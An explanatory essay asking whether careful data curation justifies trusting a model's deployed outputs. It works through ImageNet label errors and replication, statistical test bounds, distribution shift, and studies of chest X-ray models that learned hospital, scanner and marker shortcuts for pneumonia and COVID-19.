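# Is careful data curation a valid reason to trust a model's outputs in deployment?

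## The claim that curated data makes a model trustworthy

A machine learning model is a program that gets most of its behaviour from examples. Developers collect data, such as chest X-rays labelled with diagnoses, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs closely match the diagnoses. Because so much depends on the examples, developers put considerable work into data curation, which here means choosing, cleaning, labelling, balancing and documenting the training data. They often cite that work as a reason to rely on the model in deployment, when it is used on real cases after development has ended.

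The European Union has written a form of this reasoning into law. *Article 10* of its AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires systems classed as high-risk to use training, validation and testing data that meet stated quality criteria. *Recital 67* in the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains this requirement by linking high-quality data to a system that "performs as intended and safely". *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation has delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 without changing what they require. Those duties also include risk management and human oversight, so the Act does not rely on data alone to make a system safe.

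Yalta and Yalta (2026) make a more ambitious proposal in *Smart Data Portfolios*. They want institutions to justify automated decisions by pointing to an approved mix of training data rather than to a model's inner workings. Their case has some force because people affected by a decision seldom ask about a model's internals, and many failures that look like faults of the algorithm began in the data, with wrong labels, gaps in coverage or missing documentation. But they concede that good documentation does not make one source of data as robust as another, and their own measure of a data mix includes the tested performance of the model trained on it.

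In its strongest form, the argument is that users can rely on a model's outputs because its behaviour came from carefully curated data. On this view, the developers picked data that represent the task, competent people checked the labels, and the developers removed bad data, which cause many of the failures seen in practice.

The argument depends on two unstated assumptions. The first is that the model learned the pattern the curators had in mind, although other patterns in the same data may fit the labels equally well. The second is that deployment cases resemble the curated ones. Good curation makes both assumptions more likely to hold, sometimes much more likely, but both can be false even when a developer has done everything right with the data.

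### What curation guards against

"Curated" may mean that the labels are correct. Correct labels help prevent a model from learning wrong answers and a test from marking right answers as wrong. Even carefully prepared data can contain many label errors. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has been a standard test of image recognition for well over a decade. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work that put the rate of label errors in its validation set (the part that researchers use for testing) at about 20%. They also relabelled 31,250 ImageNet images. About 38% showed objects from more than one class, and 4% showed nothing from the class list.

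The new labels changed some models' scores much more than others'. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02, an image classifier that learned from ImageNet's own training labels, stayed at about 90%. Stronger evidence comes from the 1,894 images whose single correct label differs from the original one. EVA-02 was right on 27% of these and the general-purpose model InternVL3.5 on 39%, although EVA-02 was far ahead on the whole set. The most likely explanation is that EVA-02 learned the labellers' habits, including their mistakes, along with the objects.

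Representative coverage guards against gaps in the training set, such as having no children or no images from portable scanners. Balance across groups matters because, if 95% of the cases come from one group, training can reduce the average error while the model does badly on everyone else. Removing duplicates keeps copies of test images out of the training set, where a model can memorise them and get an inflated test score. Removing harmful items matters mostly for models that generate text or images, which may otherwise reproduce abuse or dangerous instructions. Documentation guards against human error, such as a hospital applying a model to kinds of patients that the developers never included in the data, but it doesn't change the model itself.

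Even when data is carefully curated and every label is right, a model may still learn the wrong thing. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no dependable link to what the model is meant to detect. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) give the example of a training set in which dogs sit in front of grass, and a later photograph of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. If the model used the grass to identify dogs, it will fail on the later photograph.

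Shortcuts in medical data often come from a confounder, a factor linked to both the image's appearance and the label, and this is usually the hospital. If one hospital treats far more pneumonia than another and its X-rays carry a distinctive marker, a model can do well by recognising the hospital, as one pneumonia model did. Curators can break this link by including equal shares of sick and healthy patients from each hospital, but they can only do this kind of balancing for confounders they think of.

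### How developers score a model

A model's error rate on its training examples is a poor guide to how it will perform on new cases, because a large model can memorise the examples. Developers therefore hold back some labelled cases for testing. An internal test uses held-out cases from the same sources as the training data, and an external test uses cases from sources not used in training.

In a hypothetical test set of ten patients, the model gives each X-ray a score between 0 and 1. Four patients have the disease, and their scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Six are healthy, with scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Prevalence, the share of cases with the disease, is 40%. The developers choose a decision threshold, say 0.5, and count any score above it as positive. The model then flags three of the four diseased patients, a sensitivity of 75%, and correctly leaves five of the six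 healthy ones unflagged, a specificity of 83%. A threshold of 0.25 would catch all four diseased patients but also flag two healthy ones, raising sensitivity to 100% and lowering specificity to 67%.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that the model scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ten patients make 24 such pairs, and the diseased patient scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUC is 0.875. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, which is convenient for comparing models but less so for a clinic, which has to use one threshold and accept the resulting errors.

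### Why a held-out test works

A score on past cases is worth having because, under one condition, it predicts the score on future ones. Let D be the distribution of cases: the process that turns up patients, images and diagnoses, each combination with a certain frequency. The true error rate is the chance that the model errs on a new case from D, and nobody can observe it directly. The measured error rate is the share of mistakes on n test cases. If each test case comes independently from D, and the developers settled on the model without using those cases, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two rates can be:

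P(|measured − true| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives √(ln 40 / 2n). With n = 10,000 this is 0.0136, so with 95% confidence the measured error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one. An exact calculation for right-or-wrong outcomes gives a slightly smaller margin. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports a margin of one point or less for a test set of that size. The margin is larger for smaller samples. If only 100 of the 10,000 cases come from a minority group, Hoeffding's margin for that group is nearly 14 points, and a model with an excellent overall score could still do poorly on it.

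This formula does not include the training data. A model trained on a carelessly assembled dataset gets the same margin as one trained on a well-curated dataset, as long as the test cases come from the distribution of interest. The formula also does not depend on how the model reaches its answers. A model that uses a shortcut will do well on an internal test, and the result is valid because the shortcut works on D. The shortcut will keep working in deployment as long as deployment cases also come from D.

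A model's error rate can be very different if deployment cases come from a distribution other than D. Suppose a model looks only at a scanner mark, which agrees with the diagnosis in 98% of cases from D. A test on 10,000 cases from D will correctly put its error rate at about 2%. At a hospital where the mark appears on half the images regardless of diagnosis, the same model has an error rate of 50%. More test cases from D would make the 2% estimate more precise but would not reveal the 50% error rate. Error bounds for a changed distribution exist, but they include a term for the size of the change, which cannot be calculated from the old test set alone.

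### What can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers built or tested a model on and the data it receives in use. Tamang and colleagues define the absence of shift as having the same joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y in training and testing. Under this condition, the measured error approaches the true error as the sample grows. The condition can fail in several ways.

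In covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or its patients may get older, but any given image would still merit the same diagnosis. A model can fail under covariate shift even though the rule it had to learn is still valid, because it learns the rule only roughly, and mainly where it had examples. If it learned a shortcut instead, the change in inputs exposes the shortcut.

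Prevalence may change while each condition looks the same as before. Sensitivity and specificity then stay the same, but the probability that a positive output is correct changes. Suppose the model tested on ten patients is used, at its threshold of 0.5, to screen 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. It flags 75 of those 100 and one in six of the 9,900 healthy people, or 1,650. About 4% of the people it flags have the disease, compared with three out of four in the test.

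The relation between input and label may also change, so that the same input now calls for a different answer. A revised diagnostic guideline can cause this overnight. Tamang and colleagues call this semantic shift, and they include cases where new inputs belong to classes missing from the training set, as when a classifier for cats and dogs is given a picture of a fox. Rechecking the old labels doesn't protect against semantic shift, because they were correct when the curators wrote them.

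Curation can itself cause distribution shift. Tamang and colleagues list sample selection bias as one cause of such shift, and give the example of someone who collects handwritten characters and discards the illegible ones. The resulting dataset is cleaner but less representative of how people actually write.

### ImageNet, built twice

If a curation protocol determines a distribution, repeating the protocol should reproduce that distribution. Recht and colleagues tested this on ImageNet in 2019. The original team had gathered candidate photographs from Flickr and other image searches, asked paid online workers to select the ones that showed the object for each class, and kept the images that a convincing majority selected. Recht and colleagues returned to Flickr, collected images from a similar period, copied the instructions and the grid of 48 pictures, and showed every image to at least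 ten workers. For each class, they drew ten new images whose selection frequencies (the share of workers who selected an image) matched those of the original set, then removed mislabelled pictures by hand. This gave 10,000 test images.

Every model they tried was less accurate on the new test set. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the average loss was 11.8 points, roughly what the field had gained in five years. Sampling error was only a point or so, too small to explain the drop. The results also don't fit overfitting to the old test set, which researchers had been reusing for years. Overfitting should have hurt the newer models most, because they had more tuning behind them, but they lost slightly less. Each point of accuracy gained on the old set went with about 1.1 points on the new one.

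That left the images. Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same pool of candidate images and changed only how they selected the images.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-selected images in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

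All three came from the same source, and their labels were prepared with equal care. But a detail of the cleaning procedure changed accuracy by 14 points, more than the spread among nearly all the neural networks in the study.

The first rule was designed to reproduce the original, yet it gave the hardest images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this effect to noise. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select an image. The errors average out to zero, but they still bias the matching, because the Flickr pool held many poor images, whereas ImageNet's first round of filtering had already removed most of its poor ones. When a Flickr image and an ImageNet image have the same estimate, the Flickr image is more likely to be a poor one whose estimate came out too high by chance,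 so matching on the estimates lets in harder images.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair ones that land heads each time, those coins have the same record as the always-heads coins, but another ten flips would reveal the difference. In a simplified mathematical version of the rebuilding, a share n/(n + α + β) of the new set follows the intended distribution and the rest follows the unfiltered pool, where n is the number of workers per image and α and β describe the pool. With ten workers and α = β = 2, chosen for illustration, 29% of the new set would follow the pool. That share shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero.

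They then did the equivalent of the second ten flips by showing the rebuilt set and part of the original to 40 new workers per image. Recht and colleagues had measured average selection frequencies of 71% for the original set and 73% for the rebuilt one. The new measurements were 85.2% and 80.7%, so the rebuilt images were actually harder. Correcting for this difference shrank the accuracy drop from 11.7 points (± 1.0) to 3.6 (± 1.5). The corrected figure depends on a fitted model of the selection frequencies, but a separate method with different assumptions gave 4.6, so the rough size seems reliable. The remaining drop may come from differences between workers, changes over the years in how workers judge pictures, a true distribution shift, or overfitting.

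The correction removes much of the blame from the classifiers, but it arguably weakens the curation claim further. A skilled team followed a well-documented protocol, checked its work on the quantity that mattered, and still unknowingly built a harder test set.

The 2019 scores are out of date as a measure of image recognition. *DINOv3* (2025), a paper on a family of image models, reports three strong models that score 88% to 89% on the original ImageNet test set and just under 82% on the rebuilt one, with the best at 89.3% and 81.6%. A gap of seven to eight points therefore remains. It is a little wider for smaller models such as the compact version of DINOv3, which scores 83.6% and 74.9% in *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026). *U-JEPA* (2026) reports a fall from 44.3% to 38.1% for a small model that learned from 12 million captioned images and never trained on ImageNet's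 labels. That model had little chance to adapt to the old test images, so its lower score on the rebuilt ones fits the view that they are simply harder.

This episode involved three kinds of evidence that apply to any deployed model. Provenance evidence covers where the training data came from and how the developers prepared them. ImageNet had a good deal of it, which made it possible to repeat the protocol. Behavioural evidence comes from running the model and scoring its outputs, which revealed the drop. A shift audit checks whether deployment data differ from development data and whether the difference changes the model's errors. The 40 new workers per image provided a similar check for the two test sets.

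## Pneumonia on chest X-rays: a model that learned the hospital

The neural network CheXNet had detected pneumonia well on held-out chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, the source of its training images. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the network to test how well it would work at other hospitals. They gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana.

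The researchers prepared the data with some care. Two of the sources included side views that weren't reliably labelled, so the team trained a filter to remove them and checked it by hand. For the NIH and Mount Sinai data, they kept all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set, so that a model couldn't score well by recognising patients. None of this affected the largest difference between the hospitals, which was how often pneumonia appeared. It was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

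The team trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept Indiana for external testing. These are the AUCs:

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In internal tests, the jointly trained model had an AUC of 0.931, against 0.750 and 0.802 for the models trained at a single hospital. But at either hospital alone, it did about as well as the model trained only there, and its AUC in Indiana was 0.815. The gap between the pooled test and Indiana is larger at a decision threshold suited to screening. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test, the joint model wrongly flagged 29% of the other patients. In Indiana, it wrongly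 flagged 77% at a threshold that caught 38 of the 39 cases.

A second network, trained to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from, was correct on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But cropping the corners wouldn't have solved the problem. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. They suspect this is due to small differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images.

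### Ranking patients by hospital alone

Zech and colleagues measured how well the hospital alone predicts the diagnosis. They used a rule that ignores the image and gives every Mount Sinai patient a high score and every NIH patient a low one. The rule's AUC on the pooled test set was 0.861.

A short calculation shows where this number comes from. Let a be the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai, and b the share of pneumonia-free cases that come from the NIH. In a random pair of one positive and one negative case, the positive case wins outright if it comes from Mount Sinai and the negative one from the NIH, which has probability ab. The two tie, which counts as half a win, if both come from Mount Sinai, with probability a(1 − b), or both from the NIH, with probability (1 − a)b. Therefore:

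AUC = ab + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = (a + b)/2

The pooled test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from the NIH. At a prevalence of 34.2%, the Mount Sinai images include about 2,869 positive cases and 5,519 negative ones. At 1.2%, the NIH images include about 265 positive cases and 21,797 negative ones. So a, Mount Sinai's share of the positive cases, is 2,869/3,134, or 0.915, and b, the NIH's share of the negative cases, is 21,797/27,316, or 0.798. Their average, 0.857, is slightly below 0.861 because the prevalences describe the full datasets, not just the test images. The accuracy, sensitivity and specificity reported for the Mount Sinai test images imply a prevalence of nearly 36%, which raises the average to 0.860.

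The same breakdown helps explain the joint model's AUC of 0.931. In nearly three quarters of all positive–negative pairs, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. A quarter of the pairs compare patients from the same hospital, and on those the model's AUC was 0.805 or 0.733, depending on the hospital. To reach 0.931 overall, the model must have ranked about 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly. Some of these pairs may have been easy for medical reasons, because many Mount Sinai patients were very ill. But the model did so much better between hospitals than within them that it was probably using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

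### Five engineered cohorts

To test this directly, Zech and colleagues built five sets of patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals, and trained a model on each. Every set had 10,000 patients from the NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. The prevalence of pneumonia was 5% overall and the same in men and women.

| Prevalence at the NIH | Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
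|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Widening the prevalence gap in either direction raised the internal AUC and lowered the AUC in Indiana. By the formula above, on test images with the same mix as the training set, the hospital-only rule would score 0.76 for the two most unequal cohorts, 0.71 for the next two and 0.5 for the balanced one.

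The evidence that internal scores rose is stronger than the evidence that external scores fell. All four models trained on unbalanced cohorts scored significantly higher internally than in Indiana, and the one trained on a balanced cohort did not. But the five Indiana scores have wide, overlapping confidence intervals, so chance may explain part of their order.

Curation aimed at a known confounder worked here. When pneumonia prevalence was equal at both hospitals, the internal AUC (0.739) became a good guide to the external AUC (0.732). The internal AUC also fell, because much of the earlier high score had come from recognizing the hospital. A developer choosing among the five models by internal AUC would have ranked the balanced one last, although it had the highest AUC on the external test in Indiana.

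Balancing also usually means discarding images. The joint model trained on all the available data had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.732 for the balanced model. The intervals overlap here too, but the joint model plausibly learned more about pneumonia, as well as about hospitals, from several times as many images. A shortcut can badly inflate a model's test score even when the model is no worse than the alternatives.

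### Two scanners in one hospital

Zech and colleagues found the same kind of problem within a single hospital, Mount Sinai, so training and using a model at one hospital doesn't necessarily avoid it. They trained a network to tell portable X-rays taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department, and it made no mistakes on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8% in the emergency department.

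The team later found that the wards used Konica Minolta scanners and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so air looked white, and those images carried distinctive text. These differences are easy to see, but the team noticed them only after reviewing images by hand. Balancing the data by hospital would have left this confounder in place.

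*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes AutoQC, a free tool that selects images from large collections of chest X-rays for manual review before training. It might have flagged the inverted images, but someone would still have had to notice that the make of scanner was correlated with pneumonia.

Some confounders are present at every hospital. Doctors treat a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube. Other hospitals use tubes too, so the model could pass an external test and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

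### What the 2018 study leaves open

The external test in Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the joint model's AUC there has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.745 to 0.885. Neither single-hospital model did significantly worse in Indiana than at its own hospital, but with so few cases the test could easily have missed a moderate drop. Internal performance was significantly better than external performance in three of the five comparisons between hospitals.

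The hospitals also used different rules for labelling pneumonia. In Indiana, people assigned labels after reading the radiologists' reports. The NIH used software with handwritten rules, and the Mount Sinai labels came from a program trained on 405 hand-labelled reports. That program counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. Most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas the Indiana patients were all outpatients. Some of the drop in performance between hospitals may therefore come from different definitions and different patients, and the study cannot separate these causes. These differences are a weaker objection to the results from the engineered cohorts, which all drew on the same two hospitals and used the same label rules.

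### Do newer models still use shortcuts?

Hospital traces remain easy to find in the datasets that researchers now use most. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 images from each of four public datasets: the NIH's, CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and PadChest from Spain. They converted the images to one format and size, cropped them to the lungs and blacked out the top corners. A standard network still identified the dataset about 99% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It did equally well on images showing only the heart, lungs and adjoining vessels, and it reached 94% on images only 32 pixels wide. Scrambling all the pixels reduced its accuracy to 63%. Dack and Dai conclude that the traces are mainly in brightness and texture, which cropping can't remove.

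A network that can identify an image's source may not use it for diagnosis, so tests on other hospitals' data are more informative. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of the same four datasets and tested them on the other three. The best model trained on PadChest had an average AUC of 0.944 on PadChest images, 0.814 on NIH images, 0.646 on CheXpert and 0.578 on MIMIC-CXR. When the models kept the decision thresholds chosen on their original dataset, many flagged almost everyone, with sensitivity above 0.9 and specificity near zero. The drop in performance depended more on which datasets were used for training and testing than on the network design.

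The size of these losses is uncertain. Rafferty and Rajan's NIH-trained models scored close to 0.5 on CheXpert, no better than guessing. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.88 for models trained and tested on the same two datasets. Each team made its own choices about which images to use and how to match diagnoses between datasets, and those choices may account for much of the gap.

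Another way to look for shortcuts is to change one thing in an image and see how the output changes. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents an image editor that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray. Two radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic. The team then edited X-rays with no disease and ran four existing models on them, including two foundation models. In all four, adding one disease raised the scores for others. For example, adding fluid in the lungs raised the score for hernia. The effects were smallest overall in the foundation model Ark+, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points.

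Part of this effect may come from the editor, which often enlarged the heart when asked for something else, but that can't easily explain a higher score for hernia. The models seem to have learned that sick patients tend to have several conditions at once, which is true on average but doesn't help to decide which disease a particular patient has.

Other recent tests are more tentative. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), one attention head, a component that controls which parts of an image the network draws on, concentrated on corner annotations in 158 of 200 NIH images. Two other networks had similar heads, but attention to a mark is weaker evidence of a shortcut than a changed diagnosis. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a model pre-trained on medical images and text. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.840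 for patients with chest drains and 0.812 for those without, a much smaller gap than the 0.940 and 0.770 they cite from earlier work on another model. They also found that three of five images they inspected showed a drain but were labelled as having none, and that PadChest included a skull X-ray labelled with lung diagnoses. Such errors make shortcuts harder to measure.

### How far repairs carry over

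Balancing still works well when the developers know the confounder. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained a model to detect fluid around the lungs on CheXpert images. They chose the training images so that 95% showed either a man with fluid or a woman without it. On test images with this pattern reversed, the model's AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Repeating the rare combinations during training, so that sex no longer predicted the diagnosis, raised the AUC to 0.84.

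A simple classifier could still recover the patient's sex from the part of the balanced model used for the diagnosis. It was right 67% of the time, down from 85%, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. Adding a training penalty that separates information about sex from information about the diagnosis lowered this to 54% but hardly changed the AUC. All these tests used CheXpert images, so they don't show how well the repair would work at a new hospital.

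Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, explain why ordinary training produces this kind of shortcut. If a model's scores are to match real frequencies, it has to give higher scores to groups with more disease. Their remedy is to convert every group's scores to a common prevalence. If r is a patient's score, π the prevalence in the patient's group and π* the common prevalence, the adjusted score is:

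r′ = (π*/π)r / [(π*/π)r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π))(1 − r)]

In the pneumonia study, 34.2% of Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH images. Suppose the model gives one Mount Sinai patient a score of 20% and one NIH patient a score of 5%. The Mount Sinai patient ranks higher, but 20% is low for Mount Sinai and 5% is high for NIH. Adjusting both scores to a common prevalence of 5% changes them to about 2.5% and 18.6%, which reverses the order.

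Kina and Petersen tested group-by-group recalibration on pneumothorax, with chest drains as the shortcut. Before recalibration, the model had an AUC of 0.995 on test cases where the presence or absence of a drain matched the diagnosis and 0.23 where it did not. Afterwards, both were 0.73. As in the pneumonia study, the near-perfect score disappeared when the shortcut was removed. The test set had only 100 images. The method also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, so it could not have corrected for the two scanner makes at Mount Sinai before someone noticed them.

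Tests at other hospitals give more modest results. Cooke and colleagues retrained an NIH model with their edited images to break the links between diseases. Its AUC for pneumonia on NIH test images was 0.746, up from 0.678 for a model trained only on real NIH images. On the other three datasets, the AUC rose by only 0.01 to 0.02. It went from 0.664 to 0.675 on PadChest, from 0.521 to 0.541 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.525 to 0.549 on CheXpert, and the last two scores are still close to guessing. The gains were larger for some other diseases, such as fluid in the lungs, where the AUC on CheXpert rose from 0.702 to 0.762.

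Trying to remove every trace of an image's source can also reduce accuracy. As Bouaziz and colleagues pushed a network harder to make NIH and CheXpert images indistinguishable, its AUC on CheXpert first rose and then fell. In a separate experiment on images from another public collection, the method that removed the most information about their source also reduced accuracy the most. This trade-off is not surprising, because brightness and texture carry signs of disease as well as signs of the hospital.

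There is also no dependable way to search for unsuspected shortcuts. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) compared 13 detection methods and found that three always reported a shortcut in artificial data that had none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated the false alarms, but in their tests the auditor still had to specify which attribute to look for, such as sex, age or race.

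Fairness corrections can also fail to carry over to new hospitals. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), from a team based at MIT, found that models used patients' demographic traits as shortcuts, and that standard corrections worked within the original data but were no longer the best choice in new settings. Trafton describes the chest X-ray experiments in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. The team trained models on images from a Boston hospital, and most were more accurate for some groups than for others. One type of correction rewarded the model for improving on the group where it performed worst, and another removed demographic information from what the model learned. Both reduced the gaps at the Boston hospital with little loss of accuracy. On data from five other hospitals, overall accuracy stayed high, but some of the corrected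 models again had large gaps between groups.

A hospital that bought one of these models could therefore have an accurate report of its fairness in Boston, and find good overall accuracy on its own patients, without knowing that the model was failing one group of them. Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, advises hospitals to evaluate any outside model thoroughly on their own data. To detect this problem, they would have to score the model on each group separately.

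## COVID-19 on chest X-rays: better matched data, the same failure

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratory tests were scarce, and many research groups built models to detect the disease on chest X-rays. They often reported accuracies well above 90%. Few large public datasets included patients with and without COVID-19 from the same hospital, so developers usually took the positive cases from one source and the negative cases from another. The hospital was a strong clue to the diagnosis in the 2018 pneumonia study, but in these merged datasets a rule that used only the source would separate the cases perfectly, with an AUC of 1.

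Some of these datasets contained an even cruder clue, the patient's age. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) lists twelve studies that took their images of patients without COVID-19 from a collection of children aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average, so a model could separate the two groups by the size of the rib cage.

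*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020 preprint; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021) investigated what models learn when they are trained to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The first dataset it used was of the usual kind. The positive images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers, and the negative images came from the NIH's collection of 112,120 X-rays.

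Balancing worked for pneumonia, but it can't fix a dataset like this, because neither source has both sick and healthy patients. Training a model not to use an image's source doesn't help either, because source and diagnosis coincide, so the model would also have to discard the information it needs for the diagnosis.

The second dataset was better matched. Its negative images came from PadChest, a set of 96,270 X-rays from a hospital in Valencia, and its positive images came from a set of 1,596 X-rays from the same regional hospital system, published by the same research team. DeGrave and colleagues used only images taken from the front or back with the patient upright, and kept each patient's images together when dividing the data. They initially expected this dataset to offer fewer shortcuts.

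Models trained on either dataset did very well on held-out images from that dataset and poorly on the other. Models trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance. If performance means the AUC above 0.5, losing half would take a perfect model from 1.0 to 0.75. The closer match did not remove the problem, because every positive image still came from one collection and every negative image from the other. PadChest also came from a single hospital and an earlier period, while the COVID-19 images came from several hospitals, so equipment and image processing could differ.

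### Ruling out other explanations

A drop in performance on outside data doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut. The network, which had the same design as CheXNet, might instead have been too complex and so more prone to pick up accidental patterns. DeGrave and colleagues therefore tried AlexNet, an older and simpler network, and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. The inputs were 1,024 features from a network trained only on everyday photographs. Neither model reduced the gap between internal and external performance.

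The original network predicted 14 other findings alongside COVID-19, which might have interfered with learning to detect the disease. Training on the COVID-19 label alone did not reduce the gap.

The most serious alternative explanation for the gap was that "COVID-19" meant different things in the two datasets. Scientific papers tend to print X-rays with visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some patients who test positive have normal-looking lungs. A model could have learned real signs of disease and still missed those patients. The gap persisted, however, when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it.

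After these checks, shortcuts are the best explanation, but not the only possible one, because the patients may have differed in ways the labels did not record.

### Finding the shortcuts

To identify them, DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced a model's output. Their method starts from a reference image x′, here a COVID-free training image, blends it step by step into the image x under study, and measures how sensitive the output f is to each pixel i along the way:

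φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

E is the average over many reference images and over blends α from 0 (all reference) to 1 (all x). A pixel gets a large value φᵢ if it differs from the references and the output is sensitive to it. The values of all pixels add up to the difference between the output for x and the average output for the references.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted areas that radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19: the left and right side markers, arrows and other annotations, the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. On one COVID-19 image, the map highlighted only the diaphragm.

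The second method was to generate images. The team trained one network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives and another to do the reverse. Each was trained against an opposing network that learned to tell its images from real ones, which pushed it to change any feature that distinguished the two. The converting networks also had to restore the original when an image was converted and then converted back, which discouraged arbitrary changes.

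These networks made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect, so the data contained real signs of disease. But they also often added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The original classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class. This shows that the changes included most of what the classifiers used, but it doesn't show which changes mattered.

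DeGrave and colleagues took a positive and a negative X-ray and swapped only their side markers. The positive image's log odds, the logarithm of the predicted chance of COVID-19 divided by the predicted chance of no COVID-19, fell by 5.63. The negative image's log odds rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. That is enough to raise a predicted chance of one in a million to about one in two.

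Pasting any foreign patch into an X-ray can change a network's output, so the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-values imply that no random patch lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and that only four raised the negative image's score more. The team also moved a negative image's shoulders and collarbones to its top corners, where positive images tended to show them. This raised the log odds by 6.57, more than nearly all random patches did.

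These numbers come from individual X-rays, so they show that a marker can determine a model's prediction for an image, but they don't measure how much of the models' overall accuracy came from markers.

### Shortcuts that pass an external test

Other shortcuts besides chest tubes also work at more than one hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from the front or the back, on both internal and external images. The difference in patient position also existed in both datasets. A COVID-19 model could therefore use any of these and keep part of its score on external data.

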